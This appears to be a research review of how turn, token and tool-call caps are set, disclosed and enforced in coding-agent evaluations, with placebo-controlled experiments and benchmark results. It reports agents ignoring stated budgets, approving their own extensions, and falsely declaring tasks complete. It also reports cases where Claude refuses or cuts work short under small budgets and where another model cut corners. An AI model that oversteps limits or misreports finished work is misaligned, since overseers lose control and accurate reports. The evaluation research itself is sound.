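Retries can undo a cap. When Claude Code reaches its turn limit in a one-off run, it exits with an error code. An evaluation script that reruns crashed tasks might treat this as a crash and give the agent a second full budget. RSI-Bench avoids the problem by counting any exception inside the harness as an unresolved task.

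### What command-line agents let an evaluator set

Many evaluations test finished products such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, so the evaluator depends partly on the limits each product offers.

Claude Code can limit turns with `--max-turns` and spending with `--max-budget-usd`. Both settings work only in print mode, which runs a prompt without an interactive session. According to Anthropic, turns are unlimited by default. The spending limit stops the run when estimated spending, including spending by subagents, reaches a chosen amount. The estimate can differ from the actual bill, and money spent before a conversation is resumed doesn't count toward the new limit.

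In March 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation that the turn limit in its toolkit "counts tool-use turns only", but by November it was telling developers to allow one extra turn for the final text response. With a limit of three, the auth.ts run would finish under the earlier description but end in an error under the later one. It isn't clear whether the software changed or only the wording, so evaluators should report which version they used.

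Neither setting caps tool calls, but an evaluator can add a cap with a hook, custom code that runs before each call. The hook can count the calls and reject any over the limit, and Claude receives the rejection message instead of a result. This is the stricter of the two loops above.

As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Command line options* listed no Codex flag for a maximum number of turns, tool calls or dollars, including for `codex exec`, the command for non-interactive runs. A general option overrides values in the configuration file, so a limit could exist there. An outside harness can still count events, because `codex exec` can print a machine-readable record with separate items for commands, file changes and calls to outside tools. The record also marks the start and end of each turn, but if "turn" has the meaning that Bolin gives it, a whole run from one prompt would count as one turn. A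 program that only reads this record can kill Codex at the limit, but it can't block an individual call.

OpenCode had no built-in limit on steps or cost when Ma and colleagues tested it, but that may have changed, so evaluators should check its current settings.

Evaluators can work around missing settings by replacing the product's own tools with ones they control. Dahal and colleagues disabled Claude Code's native tools and kept Codex's own shell from writing anything that counted toward the score. Both agents worked through a single shell tool supplied by the researchers, and the harness added a budget update to the tool's output each time an agent used another tenth of its allowance. The agents therefore had to edit files with shell commands instead of the products' usual editing tools, so their scores may differ from those of the unmodified products.

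## What changes when a limit is stated, enforced, or both?

Enforcing a tight cap consistently lowers the resolve rate in experiments, but results are mixed on whether telling the agent about the cap helps. In what appears to be the only placebo-controlled experiment on coding agents, telling a small open model about an enforced token cap helped no more than an unrelated sentence did. In a test on real software issues, a prompt with a running count of tool calls raised another model's resolve rate from 36.8% to 55.4% with the cap unchanged. The two experiments differ in model, task, unit and prompt, so both results could be right.

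### Five conditions on short repair tasks

Nabi and colleagues conducted the placebo-controlled experiment, with 5,835 runs including calibration and side experiments. Their main test used 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a set of short Python functions with human-written bugs. They tested a version of the open model qwen3-coder-30B compressed to four bits per weight.

On each turn, the model returns a complete replacement for the buggy program. The harness runs the hidden tests and reports how many passed, but not which ones. The model can't read other files or run commands, and it never has to submit anything, because the harness grades every version it writes.

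The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each condition had 544 runs, four for each of the same 136 tasks.

| Condition | Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced | Resolved runs | Resolve rate | Tokens per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | None | No | 400 | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Stated only | Budget | No | 416 | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Enforced silently | None | Yes | 291 | 53.5% | 1,179 |
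| Enforced with neutral sentence | Neutral | Yes | 330 | 60.7% | 992 |
| Stated and enforced | Budget | Yes | 315 | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The budget sentence gave the total budget as 1,532 tokens, counting both input and output. The neutral sentence was about as long and described the task as one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations.

The first two conditions each had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which stopped about a quarter of the runs, so an agent with no ceiling might have resolved somewhat more.

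### Why the experiment needs a neutral sentence

Stating the budget in the prompt gives the agent information and also makes the prompt one sentence longer, and either change could affect the code it writes. Control runs whose prompts have a neutral sentence in place of the budget statement help separate the two effects, much as a placebo does in a drug trial.

Controls of this kind have mattered in some experiments and not in others. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) found that models were less accurate when they read several candidate solutions to a problem before answering than when they solved it afresh. Much of the loss remained when the researchers substituted solutions to unrelated problems as a placebo. But the placebo itself influenced the answers, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers in that condition matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

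By contrast, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations changed their internal activations in ways that an unrelated reminder of similar length mostly didn't. An evaluator can't tell in advance how much of a stated limit's effect comes from the limit itself and how much comes from adding text to the prompt.

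### Where the apparent gain comes from

The differences between conditions follow directly from the counts of resolved runs.

| Comparison | Calculation | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced silently, against no cap | (291 − 400) / 544 | −20.0 | −25.0 to −15.4 |
| Stated only, against no cap | (416 − 400) / 544 | +2.9 | +0.7 to +5.1 |
| Stated and enforced, against enforced silently | (315 − 291) / 544 | +4.4 | +0.7 to +8.1 |
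| Neutral sentence, against enforced silently | (330 − 291) / 544 | +7.2 | +4.0 to +10.5 |
| Stated and enforced, against neutral sentence | (315 − 330) / 544 | −2.8 | −6.2 to +0.7 |

Enforcement has by far the largest effect. It costs 20 points of resolve rate and cuts the tokens spent per resolved task roughly twelvefold.

Without the placebo, the main finding on disclosure would have been the third row. An evaluator would have reported that announcing the cap raises the resolve rate by 4.4 points, with an interval that excludes zero. But the neutral sentence raises it by 7.2 points and contains nothing about the budget. The 4.4 points therefore split into two parts:

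$$+4.4 = \underbrace{+7.2}_{\text{adding a sentence}} + \underbrace{(-2.8)}_{\text{making it about the budget}}$$

The interval for the second part ends at +0.7, so a benefit of even one point looks unlikely in this setting. Before the test, Nabi and colleagues chose 10 points as the smallest effect that would interest them, and the whole interval lies well within 10 points of zero.

The 2.9-point gain from stating a budget without enforcing it is harder to interpret. The experiment had no uncapped condition with a neutral sentence, so the gain may have come from adding a sentence to the prompt, regardless of what it said.

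### Tighter caps, countdowns and other wordings

In an early test, disclosure seemed to help when the budget was very tight. Announcing a cap of about one attempt appeared to add 7.4 points on 18 tasks from QuixBugs, a set of Python programs with one bug each. Nabi and colleagues tested this again on the HumanEvalFix tasks, with a cap of 1,000 tokens and 408 runs per condition, and the advantage disappeared. The agent resolved 57.4% both under the silent cap and with the budget announced, and 61.5% with the neutral sentence. The difference between announcing the budget and using the neutral sentence was −4.2 points, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2. The researchers didn't adjust that interval for multiple comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that disclosure does harm.

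The follow-up's results for the silent condition also call for caution. Its resolve rate was 57.4% under the cap of 1,000 tokens and 53.5% under the cap of 1,532. A larger cap can't hurt an agent that doesn't know about it, so the difference is probably chance. The smaller cap had three runs per task and the larger had four. If the 53.5% is a few points too low, the gains of 7.2 and 4.4 points measured against it are both too high. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the budget sentence and the neutral sentence, which doesn't use the silent condition.

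Repeating the budget on every turn made no visible difference either. With a countdown of remaining tokens, the agent resolved 58.0% of 138 runs. With an irrelevant line in the same place, it resolved 58.7%, which is one run more. Three other versions of the announcement scored as follows:

- 56.5% when the prompt also told the agent to plan its work and stay within the budget
- 54.3% when it warned that going over would end the attempt immediately
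- 58.7% when it stated a smaller figure, closer to what the agent could really spend

None of these wordings had an obvious benefit in these side experiments, but the experiments are too small to rule out a useful effect. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 138 runs would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

In one small test, researchers renamed the functions, partly to check that the model wasn't recalling solutions from its training data. With the new names, the resolve rate was 38.0% when the budget was announced and 34.8% with the neutral sentence, a difference of three runs out of 92.

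### How far the null result reaches

The disclosure result is based on one model. Nabi and colleagues also tested qwen3-4B, which resolved 11.1% of its runs without a cap but none of its 108 runs with one, so its results can't show whether disclosure helps. The researchers had planned to run the main test with a frontier model on repository-scale issues, but they had no budget for it.

They also used only one neutral sentence, and it may not be neutral. It told the model that it was being evaluated, which might have made the model more careful. If a different sentence, such as one about the weather, had raised the resolve rate by 2 points instead of 7.2, the same 57.9% for the announced cap would have counted as a 2.4-point gain from disclosure. The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose testing a range of sentences.

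Knowing the budget is of little use to an agent in this loop. An agent working in a repository can respond to a small budget by reading fewer files, testing less often or submitting early. In this loop it can only write a shorter or more careful program, and it would probably try to write a correct one anyway. The number of failures in each capped condition (253, 214 and 229) equals the number of runs that exhausted the budget. The harness had already graded every version that fitted within the cap, so no finished fix went ungraded.

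Caps of one to four attempts also leave an agent little to plan. A countdown is most useful when the agent can change course several times, but with two attempts it can change course only once.

The unit may matter as well, since agents can't track tokens as exactly as attempts. The stated figure was also larger than the usable budget, because the harness kept 512 tokens in reserve for each response and charged the agent again for the conversation so far. If the first attempt used *c* tokens, the second could start only if

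$$c + c + 512 \le 1{,}532,$$

ignoring the short test report between them. The first attempt therefore had to use no more than about 510 tokens, a third of the announced budget. An agent that knew the total but not these rules couldn't have worked that out.

### Budget Tracker and BATS

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that disclosing a budget helps. After every tool result, the harness adds a block of text, called the Budget Tracker, that shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. Most of the experiments test web-search agents that have one tool for queries and another for reading pages, with a hard cap on each.

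With caps of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Each figure is an average of three runs. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro with caps of 10 scored 12.8% with the tracker and 10.3% without it. With caps of 100 and no tracker, it scored 12.6%.

The same paper reports much larger gains for BATS, a full agent framework built around the tracker, but most of them come from features other than budget disclosure. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.6% without the tracker or BATS and 14.6% with the tracker alone, which is 2 of the 12 points gained with full BATS. Adding modules that plan the search and check proposed answers raised the score to 18.7%, and using the budget left after a verified answer to start new attempts raised it to 24.6%.

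The current version of the paper also tests two other kinds of agent. One handles customer-service conversations for a shop in the τ²-bench benchmark. The other, mini-SWE-agent, uses Gemini 3 Flash and attempts all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Task | Cap on tool calls | Score without tracker | Score with tracker | Calls used without / with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.29 / 5.38 |
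| Customer service | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.59 / 6.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 / 45.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60 | 53.2% | Not tested | 50.7 / – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 / 55.1 |

The coding result is the most relevant and the largest. With a cap of 50 calls, the agent with the tracker resolved 93 more tasks than the agent without it, while using about the same number of calls. It also did slightly better than the agent with a cap of 60 calls and no tracker.

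### Budget information or added text?

Liu and colleagues didn't include a placebo, and their prompt gives strategic advice as well as a count. The web search version divides the budget into four bands and recommends a strategy for each. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. With less than 30% left, it should send one focused query, then verify a single fact or finalise its answer. The researchers adapted this prompt for the coding test with minor changes in wording. The agent without the tracker received neither the numbers nor the advice, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

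Some of the results suggest that the advice accounted for part of the improvement. In the customer-service test, the agent without the tracker scored the same with a cap of 30 calls as with 50, and used fewer than 7 on average. The cap of 50 evidently didn't limit it, yet the tracker still added 4.2 points. Similarly, no Gemini 2.5 Pro run on BrowseComp reached the cap of 100 without the tracker. In both cases, the tracker can't have helped by preventing cutoffs. Liu and colleagues think it encourages agents to keep working when they have plenty of budget left. That is plausible, but advice to explore widely could have the same effect without a budget figure.

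Extra text alone probably doesn't explain the 18.6-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, though. That difference is more than twice the effect of the neutral sentence in the repair experiment, but a different model on different tasks might be more sensitive to added text.

Researchers in other fields have separated the effect of the number from the effect of the text around it. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer before a deadline of four to six minutes. One group was told the total time once, at the start. A second was reminded of the total on every turn, and a third was told the time remaining.

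| Time information | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Total repeated every turn | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Time remaining every turn | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The figures are the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Repeating the deadline accounts for at most about a quarter of the gain, so the agents did use the changing number. But in another test with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a line on every turn that told agents to act with urgency, without giving a number, worked better than the countdown. A countdown may help partly because it prompts the agent to finish.

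A stricter control is to keep the counter but show false numbers. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with a controller trained to guide another model through maths problems. Token use stopped following the real budget both when the remaining budget was replaced with a random percentage and when the budget line was removed. However, accuracy levelled off at 34.7% with the random percentage, compared with 53.9% without the line, so the controller was clearly using the number. It had learned to do so in training, whereas the coding agents discussed here received no special training with the counters.

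### What could reconcile the results

The difference most likely arises because the two setups treat unfinished work differently. The repair loop's harness grades every version automatically, but in mini-SWE-agent the agent has to submit its work. Ma and colleagues added their command counter to mini-SWE-agent because agents tended to explore until the budget ran out. An agent with a correct fix on disk may still be running extra tests at call 50, and if it hasn't been told about the cap, it has no reason to submit sooner.

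The SWE-bench results fit this explanation. Without the tracker, raising the cap from 50 calls to 70 added 26.2 points, so roughly a quarter of the tasks were within 20 calls of success when the 50-call cap ended the run. The tracker recovered 18.6 of those points with no extra calls. At a cap of 70, where fewer runs were cut off that close to success, its benefit fell to 7.0 points. Liu and colleagues report only resolve rates, calls and costs for this test, so it isn't clear how many runs ended without a submission.

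Runs that hit the cap are common enough to matter in other studies too. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) used mini-SWE-agent with a cap of 75 steps, and 820 of its 8,649 runs reached it. Those runs made up 27% of all failures, although the median run took only 32 steps. To address this problem, *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) pairs a coding agent with a second model that comments on its work. After step 100 of 150, the second model's prompt warns that unsubmitted work "will be permanently lost" and instructs it to recommend submitting any edits that address the issue.

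If this explanation is right, much of the benefit of telling the agent about the cap depends on the scoring rule. A harness that graded whatever edits were on disk at call 50 would give the uninformed agent credit for its finished fixes, which would probably narrow the gap between it and the informed agent. Evaluators therefore have a much stronger reason to announce the cap when they give no credit for unsubmitted work.

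Pacing may also help on long tasks. An agent with 50 calls can decide how many to use for reading, editing and testing, and a count of what remains helps it keep to that plan. Dahal and colleagues disclose the budget selectively. Their controller proposes the next pieces of work without seeing the remaining budget, so that it doesn't dismiss ideas too early because they would use a lot of it. A later stage sees the budget and decides which proposal is worth the amount it would use. They didn't test this choice separately.

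Besides pacing themselves badly, agents on long tasks can mistakenly conclude that they have finished. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build a cheap way of processing a large set of inputs. Some that ran out of tokens did much better when the researchers let them continue. But 39 of the 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete, and some of those solutions were poor. One agent misread a truncated file, processed 49 inputs out of millions, and stopped with almost all of its budget unspent. A countdown might not have helped, since the agent believed it had finished.

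Nabi and colleagues suggest countable units as another possible explanation. The negotiation experiment offers some support. With limits of five to nine turns instead of a clock, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, compared with 4% when it learned only the total time at the start. Sehgal and colleagues caution that a turn limit changes more than the unit, because long messages no longer use up the budget. Countability can't fully explain the null result on program repair, because the token countdown gave the agent a running count and still had no visible effect.

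Models also differ in how well they use a budget, and greater ability doesn't guarantee better use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate how much more of their budget a task would need, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between an agent's strength and its budget awareness. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of a requested working time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Results for one small open model or for Gemini 3 Flash therefore can't show how disclosing a limit affects either of these current agents.

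Telling an agent its limit can also do harm. Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse to start, cut the task down or stop early with a partial result if the stated budget is clearly too small for the task. An agent under a silent cap would at least try, and it might succeed if the evaluator had overestimated the work. The lowest budget Anthropic's interface accepts is 20,000 tokens, 13 times the main cap in the repair experiment, so nobody could use this feature to repeat that experiment at its original cap.

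## Do agents keep to a limit that nothing enforces?

Agents usually exceed or ignore a stated limit on tokens or tool calls if nothing enforces it. In the placebo-controlled repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues, agents told about an unenforced budget of 1,532 tokens used 9,281 tokens per run on average. That is about six times the budget, and only 8% less than agents used when the prompt didn't mention one.

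Even the 8% saving may not reflect any effort to economise. With the budget sentence in the prompt, 15 fewer runs reached the hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which could account for the whole saving. The agent also had no command to submit its work and stop. If it hadn't yet solved the task, it could stay within the budget only by replying without code until the harness ended the run.

### Ramp's experiments with a token counter

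Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* is a more realistic test of coding agents. The company sells software for controlling business spending, so it has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion that spending controls belong outside the agent.

Ramp ran GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens per task. It first added a live counter to the prompt, with a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget, and success rates, spending and turn counts barely changed. Telling agents that their score would fall as they spent more made no visible difference either. Ramp then gave them a tool for requesting more budget, and they never used it in over 5,000 turns.

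The agents' silence about the number is weak evidence, since an agent can respond to a number without mentioning it. The unchanged spending is more informative, though Ramp gives no figures for it. It also isn't clear whether these runs ended at 50,000 tokens. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that a counter raised scores, usually by a few points. Their counter showed tool calls and came with advice on how to use them, and they tested it on different models and mostly on web searches. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

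In the next experiment, Ramp paused the agent at the limit and made it choose between extending the budget and ending the run. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the two options were presented neutrally. Approving wasn't disobedient, because the prompt offered the extension and refusing it meant abandoning the task. But the 18-point difference came from a change of wording, which suggests that the agent wasn't deciding mainly on the state of its work. Ramp doesn't report how many decisions the percentages cover.

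Ramp also tried giving the decision to a separate model, which saw only the task and a snapshot of the work. Ramp tested six models on 100 paused runs, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. Approving earned one point if the run went on to succeed and nothing if it failed, while denying always earned half a point. GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the runs that would have succeeded and 60% of those that would have failed, so it couldn't tell them apart. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided correctly 67% of the time. Ramp writes that four of the six approved almost every run, but its own table shows far more denials than that. When Ramp supplied the true probability of success for each task, all six models chose correctly every time, so their difficulty was in estimating the odds, not in applying the rule.

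### Why token budgets are hard to follow

Agents are also poor at estimating how many tokens they will need. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, four times per task. They then asked each model to inspect the codebase and predict its token use without attempting the fix. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models underestimated their use, and the error was worst for input tokens.

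Input tokens are hard to predict because the harness resends the history on every turn. When an agent opens a long file, the number of tokens this adds depends on how many turns follow. The length of a test log is also unknown until the agent runs the tests. Across the four runs of the same model on the same task, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest.

An agent that can see how much of its budget it has used must still estimate how much the rest of the task will take. Lin and colleagues showed models their usage so far and asked them at each turn to estimate a range for the remaining usage. On successful SWE-bench runs, the actual remaining usage fell within that range 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3 235B. On runs that eventually failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of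 the budget, and an agent that expects to finish soon has little reason to stop early.

The agent may not even know which tokens count toward its budget. Anthropic counts each piece of text once in its task budgets, while Nabi and colleagues counted the whole conversation again on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a budget of 50,000 lasts 50 turns under the first rule and nine under the second. Ramp stated in its counter that all tokens count, which could mean either rule.

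### Limits that an agent can count

Limits on tool calls avoid these problems, but agents don't reliably keep to them either. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions and a notional $10,000 to spend on web searches. They varied the price of a search, which changed how many searches the budget allowed. Before each question, the prompt stated how many questions the model had answered, how many searches it had made and how many it had left.

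Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Among the six open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B often exceeded it even at prices above $50, when they could afford fewer than 200 searches. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B responded only weakly to the price. When the prompt left out the number of searches remaining, and models had to work it out from the price and their past searches, none of them regulated how much they searched.

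Wu and colleagues compare the models but do not report how often each one broke the limit, and such rates are scarce for tool calls. They are available for some other numeric instructions, such as the requested working times in AgentTime, where two frontier models differed widely. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on shopping tasks with a limit on the total price of the basket. The agents kept to a maximum price in 85% of outputs and to an explicit range in 87%. When asked to spend "around" a certain amount, they came close enough in only 49% of outputs, and they often missed by spending too little.

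The high rates for maximum prices don't mean that agents would keep to a maximum number of tool calls equally well. A shopping agent can add up the basket before it answers and remove something if the total is too high, but a coding agent can't take back a test run it has already made.

### Stopping too early

Some agents stop with most of their budget unused. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which tests agents on proposing research ideas, five open models with a budget of 20 tool calls used between 21% (Gemma 4 31B) and 38% (MiMo-v2.5) of it. When Liu and colleagues raised the search cap for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30 to 100, its average number of searches rose only from 13.77 to 14.24.

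Leaving budget unused isn't necessarily a mistake. In *AgentIdeaBench*, how much of the budget a model used was unrelated to whether a larger budget improved its score. Agents can also continue for too long while staying within the limit. *JET* (Choi, Han and Lee, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on questions about codebases, forcing an answer after every step to see when the agent had learned enough. Scores levelled off while many agents were still exploring. In one case, the answer after three tool calls was better than the final answer after 26 more. *JET* also tested displaying a budget of 29 calls, but this didn't reliably reduce both tool calls and cost, and with a budget that large, a counter mostly shows the agent that it can continue.

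Stopping early does harm when an agent misjudges its remaining budget and leaves work unfinished. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, which makes coding agents, saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and sometimes cut corners or left tasks incomplete when it still had plenty. Cognition responded by enabling a million-token context window but capping actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, because the cap kept it well short of the apparent limit of a million.

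Evaluators sometimes tell a model to keep going so that they can measure what it can do with its full budget. The esoteric-language prompt described earlier, for example, forbids moving on while submissions remain. Without such an instruction, a model that gives up after one failure gets fewer attempts than a persistent one, so their scores reflect persistence as well as skill. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had the harness respond to each proposed answer by telling the model "you still have remaining tool budget" and instructing it to search more. This raised accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy levelled off.

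The risk of such orders depends on when they apply. In the esoteric-language study, the agent retries only after a submission has failed. Liu and colleagues also send their message to agents whose answer is already right, which could lead those agents to abandon a correct answer.

### Four explanations for going over

An agent that exceeds a stated limit may have lost count, forgotten the limit during a long run, read it as advice, or put solving the task first. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an experiment could tell them apart. Suppose the prompt allows five test runs, nothing enforces this, and the agent is about to start a sixth. The researcher replays the run up to that point several times, adding a different line each time. The table shows the results to expect if each cause were the only one.

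| Line added before the sixth test run | Lost count | Forgot the limit | Read it as advice | Puts success first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You have used five test runs." | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| "The limit is five test runs." | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| "Stop after five test runs, even if the task is unfinished." | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues |

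The experiment would also need a neutral line as a control. Nobody appears to have run it on coding agents, but other results are relevant to each explanation.

Models exceed their budgets partly because they lose count. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models kept to the budget better when the prompt gave the number of searches remaining than when they had to calculate it. But most still exceeded the budget when given the exact number, so losing count was not the only cause.

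Forgetting can't explain that result, because each question came with a short prompt that repeated the budget. Forgetting could still matter when a prompt states the limit only once, at the start of a long run. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested rules about how agents should use tools, such as the order of calls. It blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the model. For every type of rule, models repeated the blocked call in at most 4.08% of cases. The warning may have reminded models of a rule they had overlooked, or it may have shown them that the rule was binding; the result fits both explanations equally well.

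Many budget statements do read like advice. Nabi and colleagues gave the agent a total and specified which tokens counted, but they didn't tell it to stop. Wu and colleagues didn't explain in their prompt what to do when no searches remained. Anthropic intends the budget in its interface as advice, and Claude may exceed it if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it. Agents may respond differently to a firmer rule. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs. In 30 of those runs, the agent learned while an item was still open that using the tool would count toward its target, and it set the item aside anyway. Those models evidently don't put success above every rule, though a ban is easier to follow than a budget because it requires no counting. But vague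 wording can't be the whole explanation, because Ramp stated a penalty in its counter and spending still didn't change.

The best evidence that agents put solving the task ahead of keeping to the limit comes from training. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on tasks that agents solve by writing Python over several turns. All the agents saw their total and remaining budget on every turn. Those penalised in training for exceeding the budget kept to it much better than those rewarded only for solving the task. Agents generally complied best when any run that went over budget received a reward of −1, even if it solved the task. If such a run receives zero instead, an agent that is already failing loses nothing by continuing. However, training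 with penalties may also teach agents to plan their use of the budget, so the improvement may not come only from changed priorities.

Some frontier models can ration a budget but don't do so while working on a task. *AllocBench* (2026) gave four of them an abstract game in which a player does better by saving the budget for types of item that keep recurring. More than 70% of the time, each model waited for evidence that a type would recur before committing. When *AllocBench* presented the choice as one about using tools, the models focused on the current case and didn't consider waiting.

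## How does the size of a hard cap change the score?

Raising a tight hard cap usually increases the resolve rate considerably, but the gains shrink as the cap grows and eventually stop. Where they stop depends on the agent and the tasks. Some agents solve hardly any more problems with unlimited test runs than with three.

### A model of the score under a cap

Suppose an agent works without a cap, and let *T* be the number of tool calls it has made when it first solves a task. If it never solves the task, *T* is infinite. Now add a cap of *k* calls, and assume that it ends the run at call *k* but changes nothing the agent does before then. The agent solves every task with *T* no larger than *k* and fails the rest, so its expected score is

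$$F(k) = P(T \le k).$$

For example, an agent with no cap might solve 40 of 100 tasks by call 3, another 20 by call 10 and another 10 by call 30, and never solve the remaining 30.

| Cap | Tasks solved | Failures | Failures due to the cap | Tasks gained per extra call since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls | 40 | 60 | 30 | 13.3 |
| 10 calls | 60 | 40 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 30 calls | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.5 |
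| 100 calls | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Under a cap of 3, half of the failures are on tasks the agent would have solved if allowed to continue, compared with none under a cap of 30.

The model also limits how much a larger cap can raise the score. A run that ended before reaching the cap would have ended the same way under any larger one, so extra successes can come only from runs that the cap cut off. If the agent in the example never gives up, a cap of 10 cuts off 40 runs, so a larger cap can add at most 40 successes. It adds only 10, because the agent would never have solved the other 30.

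Liu and colleagues measured part of such a curve in their runs without the budget tracker, described earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, raising the cap from 50 to 60 tool calls added 16.4 points, and raising it from 60 to 70 added only 9.8. The silent token cap in the placebo-controlled experiment, which lowered the score by 20 points, shows the effect at only one cap size.

### Why real runs depart from the model

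The model is based on the assumption that the agent behaves the same with or without a cap, which is reasonable for a silent cap that ends the run. An agent that knows about the cap may hurry and solve more than *F*(*k*) predicts, or it may cut its work short and solve less.

The score under a cap also depends on which work the harness counts. If only submitted work counts, *T* must be the call at which the agent submits a correct answer, which may come well after the call that fixed the bug. If the harness lets the agent give one last answer at the limit, the score can be higher than *F*(*k*).

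*F*(*k*) also never falls as *k* grows, but a real score can, because agents that keep working after reaching a correct state sometimes break it. In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues found that most models broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of tasks, and for 12 of 20 models this happened more often in later rounds.

The model treats each task separately. If an agent keeps its files from one task to the next, the calls it makes on an early task can help it with a later one, and a cap also reduces that help.

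### Capping test runs in unfamiliar languages

In the esoteric-language study, agents responded differently to the same cap. For two of the languages, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sharma and colleagues limited test runs to 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem, or left them unlimited. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid of characters. Every agent still had three graded submissions per problem. The table gives scores out of 80 problems.

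| Agent | Language | Solved with unlimited test runs | Effect of raising the cap | Solved with helper code and unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Brainfuck | 64 | Score rises | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | Score rises | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | No improvement | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | Score rises | 78 |
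| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | Stays near the floor | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | Stays near the floor | 4 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment that helps explain the rest. The strongest agents rarely wrote Brainfuck by hand. They wrote Python programs that generated it, and they used test runs to debug those programs. Sharma and colleagues gave the weaker agents a small Python library for building such generators, with no solved problems in it. With the library, Sonnet's Brainfuck score rose from 12 to 64. Unlimited test runs hadn't helped it, and written advice alone had left it at 12. Sonnet lacked working code for building generators, and more test runs didn't lead it to write any.

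Haiku's flat result is weaker evidence because Haiku solved only 4 of 80 problems without a cap. Its score would have stayed near zero under a cap whether or not it used its test runs well.

The smallest cap, three test runs, is also less severe than it sounds, because each graded submission returns the number of hidden tests passed. The agent can therefore get feedback up to six times, although the last submission's result comes too late to use. However, the prompt may still have stated that test runs were unlimited.

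Sharma and colleagues warn against using a single evaluation with a generous cap to estimate scores under smaller caps by counting the problems solved within 3 test runs, within 5 and so on. When Opus had 30 test runs per Brainfuck problem, the largest group of its solved problems took three or fewer. One or two solutions came at each count from four to nine, and the last three came at 12, 13 and 19. They caution that this distribution doesn't predict the score under a cap of three, which they measured separately.

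Counting the quick solutions in a 30-call run would probably overestimate the score under a 3-call cap for another reason: all 80 problems share one session, so the agent can reuse code from earlier problems. On an early Brainfuck problem, Opus first submitted a handwritten 1,884-byte program, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed. A later problem may need only two test runs because earlier ones needed ten to develop reusable code like this. Under a cap of three, the agent might never get its generator working. When the researchers banned generators, Opus solved only 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64.

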